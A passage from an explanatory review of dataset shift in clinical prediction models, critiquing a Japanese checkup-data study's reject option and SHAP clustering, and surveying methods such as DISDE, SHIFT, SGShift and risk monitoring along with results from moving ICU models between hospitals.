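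The researchers also measured how steadily each curve rose, using Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of points on the curve. It is +1 if the point with the higher rejection rate always has the higher AUROC, and −1 if it always has the lower one. They concluded that the autoencoder was the best of the five methods because its improvements were large and steady. Checking for a steady rise gives some protection against being misled by a chance spike, but neighbouring points are based on nearly the same people, so rejecting one badly ranked case raises the AUROC at every later point.

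The autoencoder's lead also depends on the measure. The researchers repeated the Wakayama analysis with the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the people a model flags become ill. By this measure, the epistemic score gave the largest improvement, but it did not always keep its gains at higher rejection rates, and the autoencoder kept its own gains better. Neither measure shows whether the predicted risks were correct.

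### Did rejection deal with the shift?

The researchers reported the rejection rate that gave the highest AUROC, which they could find only by using the outcomes of the people in Wakayama. A curve based on 12 cases will move up and down by chance, so its highest point will usually make a method look better than it is. Rejecting four of the 12 cases at random would typically raise or lower the AUROC by about 0.06. A region that has just adopted the model has no outcomes yet, so it can't look for the best threshold this way.

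Rejecting very few people could account for the improvement. The 12 cases and 300 other people form 3,600 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.80 means the case ranks higher in 2,880 of them. Suppose ten of the cases each rank above 270 of the others, and the remaining two each rank above only 90. Rejecting only those two raises the AUROC to 2,700/3,000, or 0.90.

Something like this may have happened in Wakayama. Among the people there who developed diabetes, those the system rejected had lower HbA1c than those it accepted. People with low HbA1c who develop diabetes within a year are hard to identify in any region, because HbA1c strongly predicts diabetes and is also part of its definition (an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, a fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL, or treatment). Rejecting them would raise the AUROC even if the two regions were identical.

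This could still be useful, because someone about to develop diabetes is better off with no prediction than with a reassuring one, provided that a doctor follows up. But it weakens the case that dataset shift caused the errors. The researchers also tried the reject option on Hirosaki's own data, where there is no difference between regions, and precision–recall performance improved there too. The autoencoder gave the largest gains of any score for dyslipidaemia and high blood pressure. So the method works at least partly by removing people who are hard to predict in general.

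A stronger test would fix the rejection rate before anyone looked at the outcomes and compare the result with rejecting the same number of people at random. It would also report how many future cases the system rejected, because a high AUROC for everyone else would matter little if the system rejected half of the people who went on to develop diabetes.

### OOD detection on other medical tables

Earlier studies had applied OOD detection to actual health and medical data, although Tosaki and colleagues describe theirs as the first to do so. *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020) tested whether models are less certain about patients with an unfamiliar type of hospital admission or with corrupted values. In *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, Van der Plas, Meert and Davis used an outlier score to withhold classifications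 of sleep recordings that differed from the training data. Tosaki and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 sepsis model that "learns to say 'I don't know'".

The most relevant earlier study is *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020). It trained models to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care, using MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, and eICU, which covers many American hospitals. The researchers removed groups of patients from the training data, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and tested whether various scores could identify these patients as unfamiliar. None of the scores reliably identified any group except newborns.

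Two of their results show why an OOD score is a poor guide to whether a prediction is wrong. When they plotted MIMIC-III and eICU together, the two hardly overlapped, and simple methods such as an autoencoder could tell them apart. Yet models trained on one dataset predicted deaths well in the other. The OOD scores were barely better than chance at recognising emergency admissions, but the models predicted deaths less well in these patients, with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.84 for most of the models on patients in general.

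*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) later compared 24 detection methods on eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. The AUROC in this table measures how well a variational autoencoder separates unfamiliar patients from familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar patients | Trained on eICU | Trained on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | 0.96 | 1.00 |
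| Patients with one feature multiplied by 10 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Patients aged 70 or under, after training on older ones | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The autoencoder distinguished data from another database almost perfectly, but its performance was close to chance when the patients differed only in age group. Databases differ in how staff measure and record data as well as in their patients, so a score may reflect differences in record-keeping.

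This makes it hard to set the rejection threshold without outcomes. The natural threshold, one that accepts, say, 95% of people at the source, would reject nearly everyone from the other database in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' data. The same could easily happen in Wakayama, where the average calcium value is 12 of Hirosaki's standard deviations below Hirosaki's average. If the researchers scaled the values by Hirosaki's average and standard deviation and didn't convert the units, calcium would add roughly 12², or 144, to almost everyone's score. That would hardly change who has the highest scores within Wakayama, so the rejection curve could still rise, but it could put the whole region above a threshold set in Hirosaki.

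A threshold can also let too many people through. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* describes a model trained on tissue slides from one centre. It was perfect on that centre's slides, but its AUROC on slides from elsewhere was 0.63 to 0.69. The researchers rejected predictions that varied too much when they randomly switched off parts of the network. This removed at most 10% of the predictions for the centre's own slides and more than half of those for outside slides, but the remaining outside slides still got predictions from a model that didn't work well on them.

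Tosaki and colleagues found that energy and GEM did worse than the other scores, and suggested that methods designed for images don't always work on tables. The benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues partly supports this. With a simple neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, the energy score's AUROC was 0.14, far worse than guessing, because the network's predictions were more confident for patients from the other database than for MIMIC-IV patients. Classifiers often become more confident as patients get further from the boundary between the two outcomes, even where there was no training data. But a method that, like GEM, measures distance from each outcome group in the network's internal values was among the best in the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.99 for the same network, so the explanation is probably too broad.

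In the doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) again found that current methods detect obvious cases but struggle with subtle shifts. The thesis also supports the premise of a reject option. In two applications, comparing the quality of intensive-care units and predicting falls, predictions were worse for the patients the method flagged as out-of-distribution. Unfamiliar patients may therefore get worse predictions on average, even though Ulmer and colleagues found a large group of them who did not.

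In the checkup study, Tosaki and colleagues asked a more useful question than most earlier researchers had. They judged each score by whether predictions improved, rather than by whether it could be used to identify which dataset a person came from. Unfortunately, they had very few cases to test this on.

### Dividing shifts by their effect on predictions

To find out which differences mattered, Tosaki and colleagues calculated SHAP values for the people in Wakayama who developed each disease. SHAP values divide a prediction among the features. They then grouped people with similar SHAP values by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. They also marked which people the system had rejected at the best rejection rate.

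In the diabetes analysis, HbA1c distinguished the rejected cases from the others. For high blood pressure, the researchers rejected 30.7% of cases using the epistemic score, and the rejected people appeared to overlap with the group that had lower SHAP values for systolic blood pressure. They concluded that some dataset shifts considerably affect predictions and others do not, and put HbA1c in the first group. They hope that identifying items like HbA1c will show hospitals which measuring instruments to standardise.

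The paper contrasts this division with earlier schemes that start from covariate shift and, unlike this one, don't depend on the model. The difference in calcium units, for example, can affect the diabetes model but not the high blood pressure model, which doesn't use calcium. For a hospital with one model and limited time, this division is a sensible way to decide what to look at first.

The researchers believe they were the first to study how dataset shift contributes to a prediction model. But Ginsberg and colleagues had already published Detectron, their test for harmful shifts, in 2022, and Mougan and colleagues published their comparison of SHAP values in 2023.

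The larger problem is that the clustering can't establish that a shift in HbA1c affected the predictions. The 12 people it used for diabetes were all from Wakayama, so it can't show whether the pattern is peculiar to Wakayama. People who develop diabetes in Hirosaki presumably also include some with high HbA1c and some with low, and the same clustering might well divide them the same way.

The method also tends to separate groups by whichever feature the model relies on most, whether or not that feature's distribution has shifted. This is because clustering compares people by the squared differences between their SHAP values. Suppose two people's SHAP values differ by 2.5 for HbA1c and by 0.1 for each of the other 19 features. HbA1c then contributes 6.25 to the squared distance between them, and the other 19 features together contribute 0.19.

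A shift that changes everyone's values in the same way can't separate one person in Wakayama from another. Calcium values there are so far outside Hirosaki's range that everyone is on the same side of every split. This could change all their predicted risks, but the analysis could miss it, even though it's the kind of problem that standardising instruments and units would fix.

The clustering also left out people who stayed well, so it missed any errors in their predictions. Wrongly giving high risks to healthy people in Wakayama would lower a model's AUROC and lead to unnecessary tests. SHAP values explain a model's outputs rather than its errors, so a feature that changes predictions a great deal can still make them more accurate.

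The regional difference in HbA1c probably doesn't explain why the rejected cases stood out. People in Wakayama had slightly higher HbA1c on average than people in Hirosaki, but the rejected cases had lower HbA1c than the other cases.

### What kind of shift is the difference in HbA1c?

The gap in average HbA1c is only 0.1 percentage points, but it is highly statistically significant because there are so many records. The gap could be a covariate shift, a measurement shift, an outcome shift or a mixture. Standardising instruments would help only if it is at least partly a measurement shift.

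Age is the most likely explanation for the gap in HbA1c. HbA1c tends to rise with age, and people in Wakayama were almost ten years older. This would be a covariate shift, provided that P(Y|X) is the same in both regions. Most of the Hirosaki records also predate all of Wakayama's. To test whether age explains the gap, researchers could take only Hirosaki's records from 2018 and 2019 and weight them to match Wakayama's mix of ages and sexes. If the gap disappeared, differences between the instruments would explain little of it.

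A measurement shift is also possible. The study labels its HbA1c values as NGSP, the international scale, but the Hirosaki data go back to 2005, when Japan still used the JDS scale. JDS results are about 0.4 points lower. If the values from before 2012 had not been converted, Hirosaki's overall average would be almost 0.2 points too low, which is more than the whole gap. The label suggests that they were converted, and a plot of Hirosaki's average for each year would show a jump if they were not. Sending the same blood samples to both laboratories would be the most direct test for any remaining difference between them.

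Even if measurement differences caused the whole gap in HbA1c, they would explain little of the fall in AUROC, because an offset of 0.1 would mainly change the predicted risks of people whose HbA1c is near a value where the model's trees split. Researchers could check this by subtracting 0.1 from every HbA1c value in Wakayama and rerunning the model.

An outcome shift is plausible too, because the diabetes model leaves out age. Some of its features, such as kidney function and arterial stiffness, change with age but may not fully stand in for it. Doctors in the two regions may also differ in how early they prescribe diabetes drugs, which count towards the diagnosis. To check for an outcome shift, researchers would have to compare how often people with similar HbA1c and age develop diabetes in each region. Twelve cases are far too few for this, because a range of HbA1c with four expected cases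 could easily have two or seven by chance.

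## Once outcomes are known, how much of a fall in performance comes from each kind of shift?

With thousands of outcomes from a new site, rather than Wakayama's 12 cases of diabetes, researchers can estimate how much of a model's decline comes from a different mix of patients and how much from different risks among similar patients. The basic method is to estimate how well the model would perform at a hypothetical hospital with the target site's mix of patients but the source site's risks for similar patients.

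### Splitting the rise in average loss

A loss is a penalty for one patient's prediction. A common loss for predicted risks is the squared error. If a model predicts a risk of 40%, the loss is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 for a patient who has the outcome and 0.4² = 0.16 for one who doesn't. If 40% of such patients have the outcome, the average loss is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24.

The two groups from the AUROC example have predicted risks of 5% and 40%, which are correct at the source. At the target, the high-risk group makes up half of the patients instead of a fifth, and its true risk is 60%.

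| | Source | Imaginary hospital | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk / high-risk patients | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| True risk in the high-risk group | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Average loss, low-risk group | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Average loss, high-risk group | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average loss, all patients | 0.086 | 0.144 | 0.164 |

The loss rises by 0.078. Covariate shift accounts for 0.058 of this, the step from the source to the imaginary hospital, and outcome shift for the remaining 0.020. In general, let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of patients with features x at the source and the target, and let S(x) and T(x) be the model's average loss for those patients at each site. Then

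change in loss = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) S(x) + Σ q(x) (T(x) − S(x)).

The first sum is the covariate part and the second is the outcome part.

Covariate shift causes about three-quarters of the rise in loss in this example, but it doesn't make any of the predicted risks wrong. The loss rises because the target has more high-risk patients, and it is harder to predict what will happen to someone with a 40% risk than to someone with a 5% risk. The hospital can't remove this part of the rise by adjusting the model. The shift in outcomes causes a smaller part, through predictions that are 20 percentage points too low, which the hospital can correct.

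### How the loss can fall while the predictions get worse

Suppose instead that a new treatment lowered the high-risk group's true risk to 20%. The predictions would again be wrong by 20 points, this time too high, but the group's average loss would drop from 0.24 to 0.20, so the outcome part of the split would be negative, as if the shift had improved the model.

To see why, write f for the predicted risk and r for the true one. The average squared error is

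r(1 − r) + (f − r)².

The first term is the loss that remains even when the prediction is correct, and the second is the penalty for being wrong.

| True risk in the high-risk group | Unavoidable loss | Penalty for a wrong prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The treatment made the predictions worse, but total loss still fell because the treatment also made outcomes easier to predict. Anyone who compares only the total loss at two sites would miss that the predictions got worse.

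One solution is to compare the model with the best one available for the target. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with relative regret, which is the source model's loss at the target divided by the lowest loss that a model of the same type could achieve there, minus 1. In the two-group example, relative regret is 0 when only the mix of patients changes, which is harmless. With the 50/50 mix, it is 14% if the high-risk group's true risk rises to 60% and 19% if it falls to 20%. However, researchers need enough outcomes from the target to train a good comparison model, and a hospital with that many outcomes may prefer to use the new model.

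### Why the shares depend on the order and the loss

The imaginary hospital could equally well have the source's patients and the target's risks. Its average loss would then be 0.094, so outcome shift would account for 0.008 of the rise and covariate shift for 0.070. Outcome shift accounts for less in this order because risk changed only for high-risk patients, who make up a fifth of the source's patients but half of the target's.

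Changing the loss also changes the split. Suppose researchers use the share of patients misclassified as the loss, and the model triggers an alert at a predicted risk of 50%. The model flags nobody, so its error rate equals the share of patients who have the outcome, which is 12% at the source, 22.5% at the first imaginary hospital and 32.5% at the target.

| Loss and order | Covariate part | Outcome part | Outcome part as a share of the rise |
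|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, changing the mix first | 0.058 | 0.020 | 26% |
| Squared error, changing the risks first | 0.070 | 0.008 | 10% |
| Wrong classifications, changing the mix first | 0.105 | 0.100 | 49% |

All three rows correctly describe the same two hospitals. For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, it seems better to change the mix first, because this weights errors by how common they are among the patients it treats. But a statement such as "outcome shift caused half of the decline" means little unless the researchers also give the loss and the order of the changes.

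### DISDE: comparing patients whom both sites have

Both orders have a problem when the patients at the two sites don't overlap, as with the heart failure model trained only on men. Nobody knows what its average loss for women would have been at the source, so the loss at the imaginary hospital can't be calculated. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deal with this by comparing average losses only among patients who are reasonably common at both sites, a method they call DISDE (distribution shift decomposition).

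They define a shared mix of patients in which the share with features x is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

A group that is missing from either site gets a share of zero. In the two-group example, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for low-risk patients and 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for high-risk patients. These become 68% and 32% when rescaled to add up to 100%, a mix between those at the two hospitals.

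DISDE then goes from the source to the target in three steps, each of which suggests a different remedy.

| Step | What changes | What a large rise in loss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source mix to shared mix | The patients, with the source's risks | Give more weight to the source records that resemble the target's patients |
| Source risks to target risks | The risks, among the shared patients | Add features that explain the difference, or collect target data and retrain |
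| Shared mix to target mix | The patients, with the target's risks | Collect data on the kinds of patients that the source rarely has |

Nobody has records from the shared mix, so Cai and colleagues approximate it by weighting real ones. As with importance weighting, they train a classifier to guess which site each record came from. If each site supplies the same number of records, the method is as follows:

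1. Give each source record a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it came from the target.
2. Give each target record a weight equal to the probability that it came from the source.
3. Calculate the weighted average loss for each set of records.
4. Subtract in turn: the source's ordinary loss, its weighted loss, the target's weighted loss, and the target's ordinary loss.

In the example, a low-risk source record gets a weight of 0.38 and a high-risk one gets 0.71. A record that could only have come from its own site gets a weight near zero. No weight can exceed 1, so the method avoids the huge weights that importance weighting gives patients who are very rare at the source.

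The three steps add 0.023, 0.013 and 0.043 to the loss. The outcome step (0.013) is smaller than the 0.020 from the two-way split because the shared mix has fewer high-risk patients than the target. The last step, which counts as covariate shift, includes the rest of the harm from these patients' changed risk. If a group is missing from the source, that step includes all of the harm from the group's different risk. A small outcome step therefore doesn't show that risks are the same for the target's unfamiliar patients.

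### Testing the remedies on census data

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict from American census data whether a person has a job. In one experiment, they trained a model on data from West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. In two others, they trained a model only or mostly on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell at each step.

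| Experiment | Source mix to shared mix | Source risks to target risks | Shared mix to target mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

DISDE identified the type of shift correctly in each experiment, and the remedies improved accuracy. Adding education to the West Virginia model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without any training data from Maryland. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73% in the second experiment, and reweighting the existing records raised it from 69% to 80% in the third.

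The third experiment also shows that the sizes of the steps don't always indicate the right remedy. Its largest step was from the shared mix to the target mix, which under the method suggests collecting new data, but reweighting the old data was enough. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two covariate steps is somewhat arbitrary, so it's probably best to add them together and then check directly whether the source has enough of the patients in question.

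The West Virginia result is an outcome shift only because the model left out education, just as leaving out smoking created an outcome shift in the earlier heart attack example.

The split between covariate shift and outcome shift also depended on the choice of features when Cai and colleagues examined a neural network that classifies land use in satellite images. With ordinary training, the network lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on later images from a different mix of regions, all of it through covariate shift in the network's internal features. Training the network to use features that look alike in the old and new images cut the loss from covariate shift to 1.7 points. But the loss from changes in the outcome for given features rose to 5.3 points, so the total hardly changed. Making two sites' data look the same doesn't help if the same features then go with different outcomes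 at each site.

### SHIFT: which patients and which features?

A model's average performance can fall only slightly even when its performance for a small group of patients falls a lot. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a readmission model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% accurate at another. The whole drop of two percentage points could come from one kind of patient.

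Their method, SHIFT, is a series of statistical tests. The user first chooses the smallest subgroup that matters, such as 5% of patients, and the smallest decline that matters, such as two percentage points of accuracy. One set of tests looks for any subgroup of at least that size in which covariate shift reduced performance by more than the chosen amount, and another does the same for outcome shift. The researchers use one part of the data to find the most affected subgroup and the rest to test it. If they used the same data for both, they would often find a subgroup in which the model did badly only by chance.

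If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, a second stage looks for the features responsible. For outcome shift, it tests whether a patient's risk at the target depends only on their risk at the source and on one feature, or a small set of them. If this explanation could account for the decline in every subgroup, SHIFT flags the feature as a possible cause. This reverses the logic of an ordinary test, because SHIFT flags a feature when the data fail to rule it out. A hospital with few records can rule out very little, so it may get a long list of flagged features.

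Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The analysis used 7,468 records from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital, with 27 features.

Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall. In the subgroup that SHIFT identified for covariate shift, which was 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients, it fell by 15.4 points. The most likely source of both covariate and outcome shift was a patient's number of emergency department visits, the model's most important feature. When one feature explains both kinds of shift, its definition may have changed, so the researchers checked how each hospital's data had been extracted. They found that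 the visits had been counted differently. After they corrected this, covariate shift no longer caused a significant decline in any subgroup.

Such an analysis is useful here because retraining the model might have hidden the mistake, and recalibrating it would have adjusted every patient's predicted risk to compensate for one badly recorded feature. The mismatched calcium units in Wakayama are the same kind of fault.

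The overall fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The readmission rate was 12.4% at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital, a difference of 6.1 points. A model that predicted no readmission for everyone would have been 87.6% accurate at the first and 81.5% at the second, so its accuracy would also have fallen by 6.1 points. If the real model rarely gave anyone a risk above 50%, as is common when an outcome is infrequent, most of its overall decline may reflect the higher readmission rate. Squared error or a calibration plot would have shown more about whether the predicted risks were right.

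Singh and colleagues tested a targeted update on a different problem, predicting who has public health insurance. A model trained in Nebraska had an AUROC of 0.692 in Louisiana. Retraining the model for everyone raised the AUROC to 0.730, and updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only demographic features, raised the AUROC to 0.748. The intervals for these two results overlap considerably, so there is only weak evidence that the targeted update is better, but it did at least as well and left the model unchanged for everyone else.

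### How often does outcome shift dominate?

Liu and colleagues used DISDE to find out which type of shift reduces performance more in practice. Their testbed, WhyShift, contains five datasets from the American census and from traffic and taxi records. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model's accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87% of these pairs (80% according to the paper's introduction), outcome shift accounted for more than half of the loss.

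They suspect the main reason is missing features. For example, people with the same education and occupation earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ, but an income model has no data on the local economy. Images usually contain most of what a model needs to classify them, so outcome shift should be less common in image classification.

Outcome shift also makes it harder to choose a model in advance. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings. When they created a covariate shift by changing the mix of ages, accuracy at the source explained 84% of the variation in accuracy at the target. For income models moved from California to Puerto Rico, where outcome shift dominated, source accuracy explained only 19%, so a developer who chose the most accurate model in California would often have chosen a mediocre one for Puerto Rico.

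The 87% may not apply directly to hospitals. The 169 pairs come from only seven settings, many pairs share a source, and the researchers counted only large declines. They also measured performance by accuracy, and in the two-group example outcome shift's share of the decline was nearly twice as large by accuracy as by squared error. In a later version of the same work, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues extend the testbed to eight datasets and 172 pairs and again find that outcome shift is the most common kind. They also find that algorithms designed to withstand shifts do no better than ordinary ones.

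Clinical data also lack many relevant features. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* lists differences in standards of care and unrecorded factors such as genetic changes as likely causes of outcome shift between cancer centres. But few studies have tested this directly on health data.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) comes closest to answering this, using three health datasets. It moved models between diabetes patients who had and hadn't been admitted through an emergency department, between COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant, and between seriously ill patients who died in hospital and those who survived. Weighting the records to correct for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, and correcting for prevalence shift recovered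 less than 25% on average.

This evidence that outcome shift dominates is weaker than it looks. Lyu and colleagues chose these splits because they expected outcome shift, and none of them compares hospitals. Weighting is also a poor way to measure the harm from covariate shift. In the two-group example, covariate shift causes three-quarters of the rise in loss, but weighting would recover none of it because the predictions already matched the source's risks. Lyu and colleagues also suspect that they had too few records for weighting to work well.

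Their own method, SGShift, is more promising as a way to repair a model. It keeps the source model and adds a correction:

logit(target risk) = logit(source model's risk) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … .

Fitting the correction to outcomes from the target, with a penalty that sets most of the δs to zero, leaves a short list of features whose relation to the outcome has changed. This goes further than recalibration, which adjusts everyone's risk by the same formula. On the three health datasets, a correction using fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance. For COVID-19, the main change was that respiratory failure had become a weaker sign that a patient would need hospital care, which fits other evidence that Omicron did less damage to the lungs.

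### When doctors order different tests

Some changes in clinical practice appear in both parts of the split. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes this for changes in what information staff record about patients and when they record it.

Suppose two hospitals have identical groups of 1,000 patients, each including 100 with sepsis. At the source hospital, doctors order a lactate test for 80 of the patients with sepsis and 120 of the others. A model trained there, whose only input is whether a patient had the test, predicts a risk of 40% for tested patients and 2.5% for untested patients. At the target hospital, everyone gets the test, so the model predicts a risk of 40% for all 1,000 patients, although their average risk is 10%.

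The average squared error rises from 0.068 to 0.180. The two-way split attributes +0.173 of this change to covariate shift and −0.060 to outcome shift. The patients are the same, and only the doctors' ordering habits differ. Taken at face value, though, the figures would mean that the hospital's patients have outcomes that are much harder to predict, and that a change in their risks partly offsets the added error. Researchers can use the split to decide where to look, but they still have to find out what happened at the hospital.

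### Raising an alarm only when the loss has risen

A hospital that has just installed a model mainly needs to know when performance has become bad enough to investigate, and may not need a full breakdown by type of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this that tolerates small declines. They use "risk" to mean a model's average loss.

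The test compares two cautious estimates. One is an upper limit on the average loss at the source, from records that the developers held back. The other is a lower limit on the average loss at the target, which the hospital updates as outcomes arrive. The alarm goes off when

lower limit at target > upper limit at source + tolerance.

Suppose a model misclassifies 15% of 1,000 held-back patients, and the upper limit on its error rate is 17.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the hospital gets an alarm once it can be confident that the model's error rate there is above 22.5%.

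Monitoring is difficult because the hospital checks the results repeatedly. An ordinary test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at a sample of fixed size. Each further look gives a random run of errors another chance to set off an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of *ever* getting a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however often the hospital checks. In their simulation of continuous monitoring, ordinary limits soon exceeded their intended 10% error rate, while the simultaneous limits did not.

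Their other experiments used simulated data and images rather than patient data. In one, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Moving the digits within the frame was the only distortion that consistently set off the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest. A test for any change in the inputs might have raised an alarm for every distortion.

The guarantee applies to the average loss since monitoring began, so a sudden drop in performance can take a long time to detect. If the model in the example has an error rate of 15% for its first 2,000 patients and 30% after that, the running average doesn't pass 22.5% until after another 2,000 patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every time point, which reacts faster but will eventually give a false alarm.

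The test also has the weakness of the total loss it uses. In the two-group example, the loss rises from 0.086 to 0.144 when only the mix of patients changes, so with a tolerance of 0.03 a hospital would eventually get an alarm about a model whose predictions are all correct. At the new-drug hospital from the AUROC example, the loss is only 0.078 and no alarm goes off, though the model predicts twice the real risk for a fifth of patients. Monitoring calibration in the same way would be sensible.

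All of these methods need outcomes from the target, and hospitals often have them for only some patients. Suppose the source hospital in the two-group example learned the outcome for every high-risk patient but only half of the low-risk ones. High-risk patients would then make up a third of the records with known outcomes instead of a fifth, and the average loss would appear to be 0.112 instead of 0.086, even though nothing had shifted. Counting each low-risk patient with a known outcome twice would correct this if those patients are typical of their group. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies changes in patient mix combined with missing outcomes, using intensive-care records from American hospitals whose patients differ in age and ethnicity.

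## What happens when hospital models are moved between sites, and which adaptations help?

Much of the evidence on moving models comes from intensive care, because several large intensive-care databases are open to researchers and contain similar measurements. Tranchellini and colleagues used three of them, covering 216,536 stays, to study neural networks that predict sepsis six hours ahead. The databases were MIMIC-IV, from Boston; eICU, from many American hospitals; and HiRID, from the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland. The researchers converted all three to the same units and applied the same definition of sepsis, which 4.6% of stays met in eICU, 5.2% in MIMIC-IV and 6.3% in HiRID.

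### Significant differences and large differences

Many of the 48 time-varying measurements still differed between the databases after this conversion. The researchers counted the significant differences and measured the size of each difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 16 beats per minute and the averages differ by 8, d is 0.5. Values from 0.5 count as medium and values above 0.8 as large.

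| Databases | Measurements that differ significantly on all four summary statistics | Measurements with a medium or large difference |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV and eICU (both American) | 29 | 7 |
| eICU and HiRID | 19 | 16 |
| MIMIC-IV and HiRID | 18 | 18 |

The pairs rank in opposite orders in the two columns. A Boston hospital should be more wary of a model from elsewhere in the United States than of one from Switzerland if it judges by p-values, but less wary if it judges by size.

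Sample size probably explains part of this, since MIMIC-IV and eICU are the two largest databases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the researchers used to count significant differences, is also sensitive to any change in a distribution's shape, while Cohen's d measures only the difference between averages relative to the spread.

Some of the large differences may come from how values were reported rather than from the patients. Band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others. Tranchellini and colleagues suspect that laboratories reported them differently, which would make this a measurement shift that the conversion did not remove.

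### How much a moved model loses

The researchers trained three types of neural network at each source and tested them unchanged at the target. They compared each one with a network of the same type trained on all of the target's training data. Each cell gives the moved model's AUROC, followed by the local model's.

| Move | Convolutional network | InceptionTime | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to HiRID | 0.676 / 0.748 | 0.647 / 0.767 | 0.655 / 0.720 |
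| eICU to HiRID | 0.689 / 0.748 | 0.661 / 0.767 | 0.647 / 0.720 |
| HiRID to MIMIC-IV | 0.665 / 0.750 | 0.627 / 0.755 | 0.642 / 0.736 |
| HiRID to eICU | 0.610 / 0.702 | 0.597 / 0.703 | 0.614 / 0.701 |

The local model had a higher AUROC in all 12 comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.13. HiRID's test group had only 170 stays with sepsis, so a single AUROC there could easily be off by 0.04 in either direction, but chance is unlikely to explain why the local model did better in all 12.

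Comparing a moved model with one trained at the new site is fairer than comparing the moved model's results at the two sites. The convolutional network from Bern had an AUROC of 0.748 there and 0.610 in eICU, a fall of 0.138. But a network trained on eICU itself reached only 0.702 there, so about a third of the fall arose because sepsis was harder to predict in eICU.

The study can't settle whether the number of significant differences or their size is the better guide to these losses. The two measures disagree most on MIMIC-IV and eICU, but the researchers did not move models between these databases because they could not rule out that the two share some patients.

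### Earlier results from American hospitals

In an earlier study, *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) found smaller losses on average, but a lot of variation. They analysed 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals in eICU. For each of the ten hospitals with the most stays, they trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital from 14 features recorded on the first day, then tested it at the other nine.

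The median change in AUROC was a fall of 0.018. AUROC fell by at least 0.065 in a quarter of the tests and rose by at least 0.032 in another quarter. Moving a model doesn't change it, so these rises probably reflect chance and patients who were easier to rank. Calibration was a more consistent problem. The median calibration slope was 0.85, so predictions were usually too extreme.

When the researchers grouped hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the median change in AUROC was close to zero and the median slope was 0.97. Training on a mixture of hospitals may have made the models more robust, but the regional models also learned from 5,000 stays, compared with 1,631 for the hospital models. At typical death rates of 4% to 9%, a hospital model learned from about 60 to 140 deaths, so overfitting could explain much of the difference in slope between the two kinds of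 model. A region's test data also average over many hospitals, which hides the variation between them.

Singh and colleagues used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference to find the source of the differences. It tests which variables remain associated after accounting for others, and draws a causal graph that fits the results while allowing for unrecorded causes. In the graph, the hospital was linked directly only to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory tests. The other features also differed between hospitals, but apparently as a consequence of these.

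In the graph, race, which the model did not use, was directly linked to nine features, four of which also varied by hospital. The researchers infer that clinical measurements differ between racial groups in different ways at different hospitals. A graph like this shortens the list of features to investigate, but it can't show whether the differences come from a monitor, an admission rule or the patients' health.

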